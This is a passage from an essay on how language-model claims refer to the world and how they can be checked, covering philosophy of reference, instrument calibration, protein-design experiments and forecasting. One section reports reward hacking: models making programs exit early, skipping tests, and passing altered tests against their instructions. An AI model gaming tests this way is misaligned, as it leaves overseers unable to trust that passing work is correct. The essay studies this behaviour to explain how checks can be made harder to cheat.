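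Chatbots now answer such questions sensibly. Bender and Koller also imagined a model that learns from Java code without ever seeing a program run, and is then asked what a program outputs. Current models can often do that too. These successes don't test the argument cleanly, because developers also train models on human ratings, images and the results of running code, which Bender and Koller accept could teach some meaning. They accept the same of unit tests, which are pieces of code that state what a program should return for a given input, but only if developers equipped the learner to recognise and interpret them. That condition looks too strict. Working out what a program does helps a model predict the expected output, so training on prediction can encourage it even if nobody has told the model what a unit test is.

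The bigger difficulty for verification is that the story combines the question of whether O could pick out a coconut from a pile of objects with the question of whether the word "coconut" in O's messages refers to coconuts. O clearly can't pick one out, but a good deal of twentieth-century philosophy suggests that the word could still refer to coconuts.

### How a word can refer to something its user has never met

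Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, describe a student, Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." The sentence is false, because Gödel proved this. When Luke texts a friend that Peano proved it, he says something false about Peano. His word "Peano" must therefore refer to Peano, even though the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel.

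Saul Kripke proposed in the 1970s that a name begins with something like a baptism, in which people attach it to a person or thing, and then passes from speaker to speaker. Luke's use of the name "Peano" refers to Peano because it is the latest link in a chain that leads back to him. Hilary Putnam added that speakers often defer to experts. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but someone who points at an elm and says "that's a beech" is still mistaken, because "beech" means the kind of tree that experts call a beech.

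Putnam also imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have believed the same things about what they called "water". Yet the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids people had been using it for. Philosophers call this view externalism because it makes reference depend partly on things outside the speaker's head.

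Mandelkern and Linzen apply externalism to a model that learns from the same sentence Luke read and produces the same false claim. The model's training text is connected to people's use of Peano's name, whereas ants that happened to trace the claim in sand would not have said anything about Peano, because their tracks have no such connection. If Luke can refer to Peano without having met him or knowing anything true and important about him, lack of experience can't be what prevents the model from referring to him. Whether the model refers to Peano depends on whether it belongs to a community of speakers whose use of the name leads back to him.

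They leave that question open. If a member of the community has to draw the usual inferences, such as from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree", language models could probably qualify, because connections between words are what they learn best. A more serious doubt arises if a speaker must intend to use a word as others do. The intention can't be to refer to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs, because Luke's beliefs fit Gödel. It might be an unspoken intention to follow the community's use, which young children seem to have and ants don't. Whether a model has it depends on contested questions about minds.

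Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that a model's words can refer to things even if the model isn't a speaker. A photocopier isn't a member of any speech community, but a name on a photocopied page still refers. They argue that "Shakespeare" in a model's output can similarly inherit its reference through an appropriate causal chain from the training text. This explanation works less well when a model makes up a name for something new, because there is no earlier use to inherit from.

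So externalism refutes the simple argument that a model's words can't refer because the model has no experience. It doesn't prove that they do refer, though the photocopier example suggests that words can refer even when whatever produces them contributes very little.

### Whether training gives a model's states something to be about

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model's internal states can refer, not just its words. They distinguish five kinds of grounding: document look-up, reference, links from words to sensory representations, links among words, and the common ground that two speakers establish in conversation. They rule out all but reference as a solution to Harnad's problem, because the other four connect one representation to another. Words like "and" may be an exception, since their meaning might consist entirely of the inferences they allow. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do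 We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that the other four kinds don't solve the problem but thinks it remains unsolved.

On this account, an internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing, as smoke does about fire, and has the function of carrying that information. The link can be indirect. Most people know of enriched uranium only from what others have said or written, but their thoughts still refer to it.

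The condition about function is needed because a representation must be able to be wrong. Smoke isn't mistaken when there is no fire. But natural selection favoured certain cells in the visual cortex for detecting edges, so when some optical illusions make them respond where there is no edge, the cells misrepresent the scene. Similarly, hearts have the function of pumping blood because doing so helped past animals survive, which is why hearts still exist.

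A model's immediate function is to predict the next token, and its success at that depends only on text. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument therefore concerns the later training on human preferences. Suppose judges choose whichever of two answers has fewer falsehoods, and training makes the chosen answers more probable. Internal states that help the model give true answers will then persist because of what they track in the world. The model can still make mistakes, as the edge-detecting cells do.

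A critic could object that this training selects for agreement with judges, since they can only reward what they think is true. That seems right where the judges share a misconception. But if they are well informed, the facts explain why they preferred one answer, and so help explain which states survived. The argument is therefore stronger for subjects the judges knew about. In 2024 the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod also objected that this later training isn't what makes language models so impressive, so it would be odd if such a marginal procedure determined whether their words have meaning.

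Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is doesn't determine whether its states mean anything. Many simple animals have states that represent things, and a short stage of training can introduce a standard of accuracy even if it adds little skill.

More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that text prediction alone is sometimes enough to connect a model's words to things in the world. Othello-GPT is a small model trained only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello. Its activations encoded whether each square was empty, held the current player's piece or held the opponent's. When researchers altered the activations to flip one piece, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. Tracking the board was apparently an efficient way to predict the text. But Othello has a small board and strict rules, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect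 the argument to hold only in limited domains.

If an untrained model received random weights that happened to match a trained model's exactly, the two would give the same answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that only the trained model's states would refer, because the other model was never trained. On this view, nobody could tell from a model's answers or weights alone whether its words refer.

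*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. In reply to Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 summary of their paper, Wolfgang Stegemann similarly objects that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. But Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that models understand anything, and his example, if anything, supports their case. A thermometer that shows 20 degrees in a 15-degree room is wrong, even though it doesn't understand temperature.

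### Images, robots and tools

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that neither cameras nor robot bodies are necessary or sufficient to connect a model's words to things in the world. CLIP, a model from 2021, learned to match pictures with captions. Its training rewarded only correct matches, so they doubt that its states acquired the function of tracking the things in the pictures. In a robot system called SayCan, a language model turns a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps, which other software carries out. The robot's successes and failures don't change the language model's weights, so the body doesn't help the model's words refer to things.

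More recent robotic systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, learn from images, language, and the robot's own posture and movements together. Training preserves some of their internal states because they help the robot bring about the right result. This connects those states to objects much more directly than text can.

When an agent uses tools, it is unclear whether the language model, another component, or the whole system over time does the referring. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model's states may represent features that don't match any human concept. For instance, a state that seems to track "full" might track something that coincides with fullness in the training data but differs from it elsewhere.

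### Putnam's argument that theory cannot fix reference

In the 1970s Putnam, whose work on elms and water had tied reference to causes, produced an argument that threatened to unsettle reference altogether. The easiest version reassigns words to things. Let an interpretation $I$ assign an object to each name and a set of objects to each predicate. Choose any permutation $\pi$, a rule that swaps objects around, and define a new interpretation:

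$$I'(a)=\pi(I(a)),\qquad I'(P)=\{\pi(x): x\in I(P)\}.$$

Then $I'(a)$ is in $I'(P)$ exactly when $I(a)$ is in $I(P)$, so every simple sentence keeps its truth value. The same is true of sentences that use relations, "all" or "some".

Suppose $\pi$ swaps the tank and the church. "The tank" now refers to the church, and "holds water" applies to the church because it has taken the place of the tank, which holds water. "The tank holds water" is therefore still true. PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* summarises a version in which "cat" might apply to cherries.

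Observation reports don't help, because they keep their truth values too. Khlentzos (2025) explains in *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* that anyone who believes in a world independent of our theories then has to say what makes one interpretation the intended one, when a rival satisfies every observational and theoretical constraint. Putnam thought it absurd that "cat" might really mean cherries, and he took that absurdity as a reason to reject the idea of a world independent of our theories.

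The obvious answer is that tanks, not churches, caused people to use the word "tank". Putnam replied that a causal theory of reference is just more theory, and that the word "causes" can be reinterpreted like any other. Many philosophers think this begs the question. The causal theory requires that tanks actually cause the use of "tank", not just that a sentence about causes come out true under some interpretation. David Lewis, in *Putnam's Paradox*, concluded that the argument refutes only global descriptivism, the view that a whole language gets its reference from whatever makes its theory true. New words can still get their reference from old ones, as "boulder" did in the small dictionary.

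The argument supports Harnad's point about dictionaries. The swap would preserve every relation among the words in a model's training text, so coherence, or even the truth of every sentence, isn't enough to connect "tank" to tanks. But it would also preserve everything the townspeople say, so the argument gives no reason to think that their words refer and a model's don't. If causal history fixes what the townspeople mean, the question is whether the model inherits that history. The swap also doesn't change whether any sentence is true, so it gives no reason to doubt any particular claim.

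### What the model can say about the tank

Reference allows a claim to be true or false, and evidence helps to show which it is. On a causal account, reference and evidence each depend on a chain of causes that starts at the thing the claim is about, but the two chains carry different information. For example, people built a tank, called it "the tank on the hill" and wrote about it, and eventually a user typed those words into a chatbot. That history can determine which tank the chatbot's answer is about. But it would have been the same whether the tank was 65 or 20 per cent full at noon, so it isn't evidence of how full the tank was.

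A model without a gauge reading can therefore make a definite claim about the correct tank with no basis for judging whether it is true. Even a model's mistakes may depend on its words referring to something. The claim that Keller is the mayor is false because "Keller" still refers to Keller, who has left office. But when a name is invented, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", a checker has no city to examine.

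Descriptions need more care than names because the person they refer to can change. If a model has read that Keller, then the mayor, lives on Mill Street, and it outputs "the mayor lives on Mill Street" after Keller has left office, "the mayor" refers to Keller's successor. A checker who visits Keller's house will confirm the information the model stored, but not the truth of its statement.

A reader can verify a model's answer without first resolving the dispute about whether models refer, but has to settle which thing the answer concerns. Even if the sceptics are right that a model's words refer to nothing by themselves, a reader who knows the town will take "the tank on the hill" to mean a particular tank, and can check the claim under that interpretation.

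Connecting the model to a gauge supplies evidence, but it also adds another link that can fail. Suppose an electrician has swapped two cables, so the reading labelled "hill" comes from the quarry. The gauge is accurate and the model reports its number correctly, but "the tank on the hill" still refers to the tank on the hill, while the evidence is about the tank at the quarry. Tracing the cable would reveal the mistake, but reading the gauge again or buying a better one would not.

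## Checking against the world by observation, test and outcome

Suppose someone has traced the cable and found that the gauge measures the tank on the hill. Reading the gauge is then a world check of the claim that the tank is more than half full, because the water moves the gauge. If the claim were false, the reading would probably be different, and the person who made the claim can't change the reading without changing the water level.

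Other ways of checking the claim lack one of these features. Rereading the morning's log gives the same result whether or not a pipe has burst since. If the operator announces that the tank is fine and then fills in the reading by hand, the announcement will pass the check even if it is false.

A speaker's control over the fact itself doesn't make a check of the claim less reliable. If an operator says at ten o'clock that the tank will be more than half full at noon, and then runs the pump until it is, the claim is true and the gauge correctly confirms it, but the reading doesn't show that the operator is good at forecasting. Similarly, a widely believed prediction that a bank will fail can start the run that ruins it.

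Claims about the past are harder to check because only traces of the events remain. Nobody can now observe Elizabeth I's death, but a conservator could date the ink and paper of Manningham's diary, which describes it. That would expose a nineteenth-century forgery, though it couldn't show that the chaplain told Manningham the truth.

### How far a reading should change a belief

The rule for weighing agreeing witnesses also applies to instruments. The odds after the check equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. The operator estimates from the log and the usual rate of draining that there is a 70 per cent chance that the tank is more than half full, or odds of 7 to 3 (2.33). The gauge shows "over half" 95 per cent of the time when that is true and 10 per cent of the time when it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 95/10, or 9.5. If the gauge now shows "over half", the odds rise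 to about 22 to 1, a probability of about 96 per cent.

| Gauge | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the tank is over half full |
|---|---|---|
| Working, shows "over half" | 9.5 | 96% |
| Working, shows "half or less" | 0.056 | 11% |
| Stuck on "full" | 1 | 70% |

A gauge stuck on "full" gives the same reading at every level, so looking at it should not change how confident the operator is about the level.

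Before looking, the operator can't know whether a working gauge will raise or lower their confidence. It has a 69.5 per cent chance of showing "over half", and the operator's confidence after each possible reading, weighted by the chance of that reading, averages 70 per cent, the same as before looking. This is true of every check, so a result that someone knows in advance will raise their confidence isn't evidence.

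The false alarm rate of 10 per cent is also an average. The gauge might wrongly show "over half" 40 per cent of the time when the tank is just under half full, but only 2.5 per cent of the time at lower levels. These rates average to 10 per cent if the tank is just under half full in a fifth of the cases where the claim is false. In that case, 80 per cent of the false claims that pass are about tanks just under half full, so the reading is much better at ruling out an almost empty tank than one that is 48 per cent full.

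### Severe tests

Karl Popper held that surviving tests that could have refuted a theory counts in its favor, and he called demanding tests of this kind severe. In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher Mayo (2025) thinks Popper never worked the idea out adequately. On her account, data support a hypothesis only if they agree with it and the hypothesis would very probably have fit the test results less well if it were false.

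Le Verrier's prediction of Neptune's position passed such a test, as it was right to within about one degree. If his calculation had been irrelevant, the planet could have been anywhere along the 360 degrees of the zodiac, and the chance of its being that close would have been about one in 180. By contrast, almost no night's observing could have refuted the claim that the solar system contains some undiscovered object.

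The severity of a test depends on the whole procedure. An operator who wants good news might read the gauge up to ten times, stopping at the first "over half". If the gauge's errors are independent, a tank that is half full or less will produce that reading at least once with probability $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65 per cent. A fuller tank will almost always produce it. For anyone told only that the gauge showed "over half", the likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.5, which raises a probability of 70 per cent to 78 per cent, rather than to the 96 per cent that a single reading would justify. Someone who saw all the readings might draw the opposite conclusion, because nine readings of "half or less" followed by one of "over half" are strong evidence that the tank is not over half full.

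Statisticians disagree about how to judge the evidence once the full data are available. Noah van Dongen, Jan Sprenger and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers hold that it then depends only on how probable the data are under each hypothesis. Mayo objects that this treats a hypothesis chosen to fit the data like one stated beforehand. She cites the statistician George Barnard, who pointed out that one can always propose that things had to turn out exactly as they did, which gives the data a probability of 1. A Bayesian can reply that such a hypothesis starts with a tiny prior probability, so even a huge likelihood ratio in its favor won't make it credible. That seems right in principle, but people are poor at assigning low priors to ideas they have just thought of. Stating the claim and the test before looking at the data avoids much of the problem.

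Mayo also warns against comparing a claim with only one alternative. One white swan refutes "all swans are black", so the ratio in favour of "90 per cent of swans are white" over that claim is infinite, but one swan hardly tests the 90 per cent figure. Similarly, a wet dipstick refutes "the tank is empty" but doesn't show that the tank is more than half full. The ratio of 9.5 for the gauge is useful because it compares the claim with its denial, which covers every other level.

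### Reading an instrument

World checks vary a good deal in speed and in what else has to be right:

| Check | What it needs | Delay | Main cost | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading an instrument | The right object and a calibrated instrument | Seconds | Installation and recalibration | The instrument jams or drifts |
| Running code | A program, test inputs and expected results | Seconds to hours | Writing good tests | The tests omit the inputs that fail |
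| Doing an experiment | Materials, controls and a way to measure the effect | Days to years | Staff, materials and equipment | Something else produces the signal |
| Waiting for an event | A dated prediction and a rule for deciding it | Until the date | Acting without the answer | The rule is ambiguous |

A water gauge's reading of 65 per cent is only as good as the marks somebody put on its scale. Metrologists, who study measurement, deal with this through traceability. JCGM's international vocabulary entry *metrological traceability* defines it as a property of a measurement result that a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations" connects to a reference. Calibrating an instrument means comparing it with a better-known standard and recording how its readings relate to the standard's values.

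The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a typical calibration chain. A company sends its reference instrument to NIST, which returns it with a report of the results and their uncertainty. The company uses this instrument to maintain a working standard, against which it calibrates its customers' instruments. After a suitable interval, customers send their instruments back for recalibration.

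Each link adds uncertainty. For a depth gauge, say the national standard contributes 0.1 mm, the company's reference 0.5 mm, its working standard 2 mm and the gauge itself 20 mm. If the errors are independent, the total is

$$\sqrt{0.1^2+0.5^2+2^2+20^2}\approx 20.1\text{ mm}.$$

Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the gauge. In a tank four metres deep, 20 mm is half a percentage point, which is accurate enough to distinguish 65 per cent full from 50 but not to detect a slow leak within an hour. Possolo, Bruce and Watters likewise stress in *Metrological Traceability* that traceability doesn't guarantee that a measurement is fit for its purpose.

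Owning an instrument that NIST has calibrated is also not enough to make a result traceable. As Possolo and colleagues explain, whoever supplies the result must document how they measured it and describe every link in the calibration chain, and the user must assess whether the claim of traceability is valid. NIST's calibration results normally apply only to the particular instrument at the time of the test, and a gauge with complete records can still fail soon afterwards.

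### Running code

A chatbot that writes a program usually claims, at least implicitly, that the program works. A computer can test this by running the program on chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with expected results. A test run covers only the inputs tried, unlike a formal proof about the software, but it shows how the program behaves on a physical machine.

The value of passing a set of tests depends on how likely the tests were to expose a fault. If a bug affects one input in 1,000, a hundred random tests will miss it about 90 per cent of the time, so passing them gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 in favour of the program being free of that bug. With 3,000 tests, the chance of missing it falls to about 5 per cent and the ratio rises to 20. Random tests are still poor at finding faults that only rare inputs trigger, such as a date on 29 February.

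In 2023 Jiawei Liu and colleagues measured the effect of using too few tests in HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems. When they increased the number of tests about eightyfold, models' pass rates fell by as much as 28.9 per cent. The programs were the same, so the original tests had missed faults in them.

A test's expected results can be wrong too. A test of a tax calculator, for example, compares its output with a figure that a programmer entered. If the programmer misread the tax rules, a correct program will fail and one with the same mistake will pass. Running the program shows what it does on that machine, but judging whether the result is correct requires checking it against the tax rules.

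### Doing an experiment

In an experiment, researchers change something to see what happens, so they can check claims about things that don't yet exist. Protein designers, for example, try to create proteins that bind to a chosen target protein, which may be useful as drugs. Each new design comes with the claim that it will bind, and to check that claim researchers have to make the protein and test it.

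In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory evidence of binding for five targets. One success per target would be enough to make that statement true. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the count as 35 successes among 322 designs, or 10.9 per cent. GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional structures, and specialised models then supplied amino-acid sequences and selected candidates for the laboratory. Laboratory tests therefore did not confirm the claimed binding for about nine in ten of the selected designs.

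The task in the second round was to write new sequences for proteins that already bound their targets. For six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, 128 of 182 redesigned versions (70 per cent) bound their targets, as did 179 of 272 fragments based on therapeutic antibodies (66 per cent). These rates are much higher than in the first round, as one would expect when starting from known binders.

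OpenAI also used MotifBench, a test that scores protein designs with software that predicts how proteins fold, without anyone making the proteins. Of an unreleased model's designs, 43.7 per cent met the test's criteria, compared with 27.8 per cent for the specialised program RFdiffusion. Such scores may help in choosing designs, but OpenAI's earlier *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* described computer-only evaluations as often of limited value, because it is unclear whether better scores mean better proteins in practice.

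A larger experiment by Anthropic shows how independent, blinded testing can turn a sensor's signal into evidence. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes how two Claude models used open-source tools to design proteins for 16 targets. Each run produced a ranked list of 30 designs per target, which two outside laboratories made and tested. Anthropic shuffled the sequences and withheld each one's model and rank, and neither laboratory saw the other's data. Anthropic had an interest in the result, but it would have been hard for the company or the model to influence the measurements.

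One laboratory fixed each design to a sensor and passed the target over it at five increasing concentrations. When the target binds, the signal rises in a curve, then falls as the target comes off. The other laboratory used a different arrangement and attached the designs to part of an antibody. In its test of one design against a Nipah virus protein, the signal passed the quality check but jumped in a square step, and an unrelated protein produced the same step. This pattern is typical of a change in the liquid, not of binding, so Shanehsazzadeh counted the design as a failure.

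Controls also help to interpret negative results. None of the 90 designs for a bacterial protein called MBP bound it, but a known binder did, so the failures were not due to a faulty target. Another target, a form of the growth factor GDF-8, clumped together and stuck to the sensors by itself. Good and bad designs would have produced similar signals, so Shanehsazzadeh excluded all 120 designs for that target.

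Of the remaining 1,320 designs, 354 (27 per cent) bound. The laboratories agreed on 89 per cent of the designs that both measured. Anthropic wrote the rule for combining their results after seeing both sets, which can make a test easier to pass. The rule made little difference here, since one laboratory's own classification gives 336 binders (25 per cent). Anthropic also released the data needed to recompute each decision.

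The two companies used different targets, tools and procedures, so we cannot conclude from their success rates of 27 and 10.9 per cent that Claude is the better protein designer. Within Anthropic's experiment alone, the rate ranged from 80 per cent for one target to zero for MBP. The same caution applies to 凤凰网's comparison of OpenAI's result with the 19 per cent in the original RFdiffusion paper.

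### When claims arrive faster than experiments

In Anthropic's experiment, a model could produce 30 protein designs for one target in a day, on a computing budget of $10,000. Making and testing proteins generally takes longer, and many other experiments take far longer. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

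In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection. Among those who saved time with AI, 46 per cent spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. The researchers recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and a growing backlog could also have causes other than AI. Still, the finding makes sense, because AI can suggest hypotheses in seconds but doesn't speed up physical steps in testing them, such as growing cells.

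When there are too many claims to test, knowledge-only checks and computer predictions can help decide which to test first. In 41 of Claude's ranked lists, 20 of the first-place designs bound (49 per cent), compared with 28 per cent of all designs on the lists. The odds of binding were therefore about 2.4 times as high for a first-place design as for the lists overall, which is its likelihood ratio. Testing only the top five designs on each list would have found at least one binder for 27 of the lists, with a sixth of the laboratory work.

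The scores behind the rankings were less useful for identifying targets where designs would rarely or never succeed. The three targets with the fewest successes had median scores of 0.68 to 0.70, while two much more successful targets had medians of 0.72. Nobody could have predicted from those scores that all 90 designs for MBP would fail.

### Waiting for a predicted event

Some claims can't be checked until a certain date. "Keller will still be mayor on 1 March" needs a rule for deciding whether it is true, such as checking the council's official list at noon that day. Waiting takes little equipment, but the town may have to make decisions before it has the answer.

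One outcome is weak evidence of how good a forecaster's probabilities are. If one forecaster gave Keller a 70 per cent chance of staying in office and another gave 90 per cent, and Keller stayed, the result favours the second by a ratio of only 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. If both made twenty independent forecasts with those same probabilities and 18 came true, the ratio would be about 10. Judging a forecaster therefore takes many questions, and questions that depend on the same election or war don't count as independent.

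The Brier score measures such a record. It is the average of $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, so lower is better. If the true chance of an event is $q$, the expected score for one forecast is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The forecaster controls only the term $(p-q)^2$, which is smallest when $p=q$, so both exaggerating confidence and hedging make the expected score worse. The other term remains even for a perfect forecaster and is largest for events as unpredictable as a coin toss, so comparing scores from different sets of questions can be misleading.

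### Training models on results

Developers can use test results to improve a model as well as to check it. In reinforcement learning on code, a model writes many programs, a computer runs them against tests, and training makes the model more likely to write programs like those that passed. The Chinese company DeepSeek used compilers and test cases this way to train R1, a reasoning model it released in January 2025.

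Benjamin Turtel and colleagues applied the method to forecasting in 2025. They trained a model with 14 billion parameters on questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. They gave it related news headlines and based its reward on the actual outcomes. The trained model was at least as accurate as OpenAI's much larger o1, and its probabilities were considerably better calibrated.

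Researchers can test a model's forecasts without a long wait by using questions that have already been settled, but the model may have read the answer instead of predicting it. For example, its training text might mention the winner of an election, or it might be given a headline from the day after the vote. Researchers can prevent this by using only events later than the model's training text and only headlines from before each outcome.

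Training on results adds observations to a model's stored knowledge, so it can raise the limit that the data processing inequality places on later answers. A model that has learned from thousands of past elections may forecast the next one better, but that forecast still comes from stored knowledge, and checking it requires the actual election result.

### Tests that miss the point and models that exploit them

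A test can accurately measure something slightly different from what was claimed. Anthropic's experiment measured whether the designed proteins bound their targets, but it didn't determine the structure of any bound pair, so where each protein attaches remains a prediction. Finding out whether any of them would help a patient takes cell experiments, animal studies and clinical trials.

Software tests often have the same weakness. The benchmark SWE-bench has models fix real faults in published programs and counts a fix as successful if the repaired program passes its tests. In 2025, Boxi Yu and colleagues wrote additional tests and identified 345 incorrect fixes that the benchmark had counted as successes. Some of these may have been honest attempts that happened to satisfy weak tests.

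Training on test results makes weak tests more dangerous, because it rewards whatever passes. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2025 how a reasoning model in training learned to make programs exit before all the tests had run, which the system recorded as a success. The model also learned to skip the tests. Each pass was a real observation of a running computer, but it no longer depended on whether the program worked.

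Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini built a benchmark to measure this behaviour. They altered tests to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by violating them. In one version, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the time. If a model without a correct solution passes that often, a pass has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3 in favour of correctness, even if every correct program passes. Hiding the tests from the model nearly eliminated the cheating but also made honest work harder, because programmers use failing tests to find their mistakes.

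A developer can keep some tests secret, run them on a machine that the model can't alter and replace them regularly. Like Anthropic's shuffled sequences, these precautions make it difficult to change the result without changing the fact being checked.

### False data at the point of entry

Blockchains show that a system can protect its records very well and still act on a false claim. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so that no single one can secretly alter it. Some run smart contracts, which are programs that make payments automatically. A contract might pay a water company if the tank on the hill is more than half full at noon.

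To check a contract, the computers each run it and compare results. They can recompute a sum, but they can't observe the tank, and if each one queried the gauge separately they might get different readings. A person or program, called an oracle, therefore has to supply a single reading as input. The difficulty of ensuring that this reading is true is called the oracle problem. Once the reading is on the ledger, the network can show who submitted it and that nobody has changed it since, but it preserves false readings in the same way as true ones.

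Some designers take the median of several oracles' reports, which helps against one bad source but not against several that copy the same faulty feed. Others require a deposit that an oracle loses if its report is found to be false. Somebody must then decide whether the report was false, either by making another observation or by holding a vote.

In March 2025, the betting site Polymarket relied on a vote to settle a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the Trump administration before April. About $7 million had been bet on it. Polymarket settled disputed markets through a system called UMA, in which holders of a digital token vote on the answer. The system rewards voters who side with the majority and penalises the others, so a voter who expects the majority to be wrong has a financial reason to vote with them.

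The vote settled the market as "Yes", although the two governments had not signed a deal. Ukrainian officials had said in February that they had agreed on terms, so the "Yes" side could argue from the question's wording. According to press reports, one holder had cast about five million tokens through three accounts, roughly a quarter of the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its own clarification of the question but refused to refund the losing side. The contracts paid out as programmed. The governments signed the deal on 30 April.

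## Whether the means of checking can itself be checked

Someone who reads 65 per cent on the tank's gauge already believes that the cable runs to the right tank, that the scale shows percentages and that the needle can still move. These beliefs don't come from the reading. If every observation depends on stored knowledge in this way, perhaps people only ever compare claims with other claims, never with the world. There would then be no real difference between checking a claim against knowledge alone and checking it against the world.

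### Comparing a sentence with a cathedral

The Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists, argued about this in the 1930s. Observations enter science as written reports, which the Circle called protocol sentences. Neurath (1932), in *Protocol Sentences*, held that these reports are factual sentences like any others and that scientists may discard them. He imagined a scholar called Kalon who writes with both hands at once, recording with one that he saw only a table in the room and with the other that he saw only a bird. Scientists would have to discard at least one of these reports, though nothing in either shows which.

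Neurath held that scientists compare a new sentence with the system of sentences they already accept. He pictured a sorting machine that rings a bell when a new report contradicts the system. Someone must then replace the report or rebuild the machine. He compared scientists to sailors who have to rebuild their ship at sea, because no reports are beyond doubt and so scientists cannot start again from them.

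Schlick (1934), in *The Foundation of Knowledge*, replied that a consistent fairy story would then be as true as a chemistry textbook, which is a version of the isolation objection. He thought that people make contact with reality through "confirmations", such as "here now blue". A person can understand these words only while attending to the blue thing, so they understand the words and see that they are true at the same time. But a confirmation lasts only a moment. If Schlick writes down that M. S. saw blue on a certain day in April 1934, that is an ordinary report, which may be wrong.

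Schlick's everyday example, which Lewis (1991) recounts in *Hidden Agendas*, was a guidebook that gives the number of spires on a cathedral. Schlick said he could check the number by standing in front of the building. His opponents thought the idea of comparing a sentence with a fact was bad metaphysics. Carl Hempel, who sided with Neurath in 1935, maintained that people can compare sentences only with other sentences.

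Carnap, in *Truth and Confirmation*, accommodated both sides by separating two operations. Suppose I see a key on my desk and accept the sentence "There is a key on my desk." I then compare that sentence with others I have accepted, and if they clash, I may give up either the new sentence or an old one. Carnap called the first operation indispensable and the second auxiliary. He disliked the word "comparison" for the first, because people compare things in some respect, such as colour or size, and a sentence doesn't resemble a key. He preferred "confrontation", meaning finding out whether the fact is as the sentence describes it.

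That seems to answer Hempel, because although counting spires produces a sentence, the person counting doesn't get the number from another sentence. But in 1983 Donald Davidson revived the objection in a form that doesn't depend on written reports. He argued that a sensation can cause a belief but can't be a reason for it, because a sensation isn't true or false and so can't entail anything or make it probable. Only another belief can be a reason. Brons (2016), in *Putnam and Davidson on Coherence, Truth, and Justification*, reads this as a coherence theory of justification, although it looks at first like a coherence theory of truth.

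Some philosophers reply that experience can justify belief directly, since an experience that causes a belief can also be related to it in other ways. But a checker doesn't need to settle this dispute. Davidson accepts that the cathedral causes the visitor's belief, and a likelihood ratio requires only that the visitor would probably have believed something different if the cathedral had a different number of spires.

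### What a failed test leaves open

In 1906 the physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone. A prediction $O$ follows from the hypothesis $H$ together with assumptions about instruments and conditions:

$$(H \land A_1 \land \dots \land A_n) \to O$$

If $O$ turns out false, it follows only that at least one of $H, A_1, \dots, A_n$ is false. In 1951 W. V. Quine extended the point to all of a person's beliefs, and held that a person can keep any belief, whatever they experience, by changing enough of the others. When Uranus and Mercury strayed from their predicted orbits, Le Verrier kept Newton's law and attributed each discrepancy to an unseen planet. The planet he proposed for Uranus, Neptune, existed, but the one he proposed for Mercury did not.

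A successful prediction has the same weakness. In Schlick's early account of verification, as Lewis sets it out, a scientist derives a prediction from a claim and some auxiliary assumptions. If an observation matches the prediction, the claim and the assumptions all count as verified. But two false assumptions can cancel out. A gauge that reads 10 points too high will show the predicted value if the tank has lost 10 points through a leak.

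Jon Dorling showed in 1979, with examples from the history of science, that probability can be used to divide blame that logic alone can't assign. Suppose the operator is 90 per cent sure that the tank is more than half full and, independently, 80 per cent sure that the gauge works. A working gauge is always right, and a broken one shows each result half the time. The gauge shows "half or less". The operator then tries a dipstick that is right 95 per cent of the time, and it shows "over half".

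| | Tank over half full | Gauge broken |
|---|---|---|
| Before any reading | 90% | 20% |
| After the gauge shows "half or less" | 50% | 56% |
| After the dipstick shows "over half" | 95% | 96% |

The operator can hardly tell from the gauge reading alone whether the tank or the gauge is at fault. The dipstick reading nearly settles the question because dipsticks and gauges fail for different reasons. Quine is right that the operator could still trust the gauge and reject the dipstick without contradiction, but there is only about a 4 per cent chance that the gauge is right and the dipstick wrong. That figure depends on the starting probabilities, which come from stored knowledge. Someone who started out certain that the gauge was right would blame the tank whatever the dipstick showed.

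### Ten days with a fuel gauge

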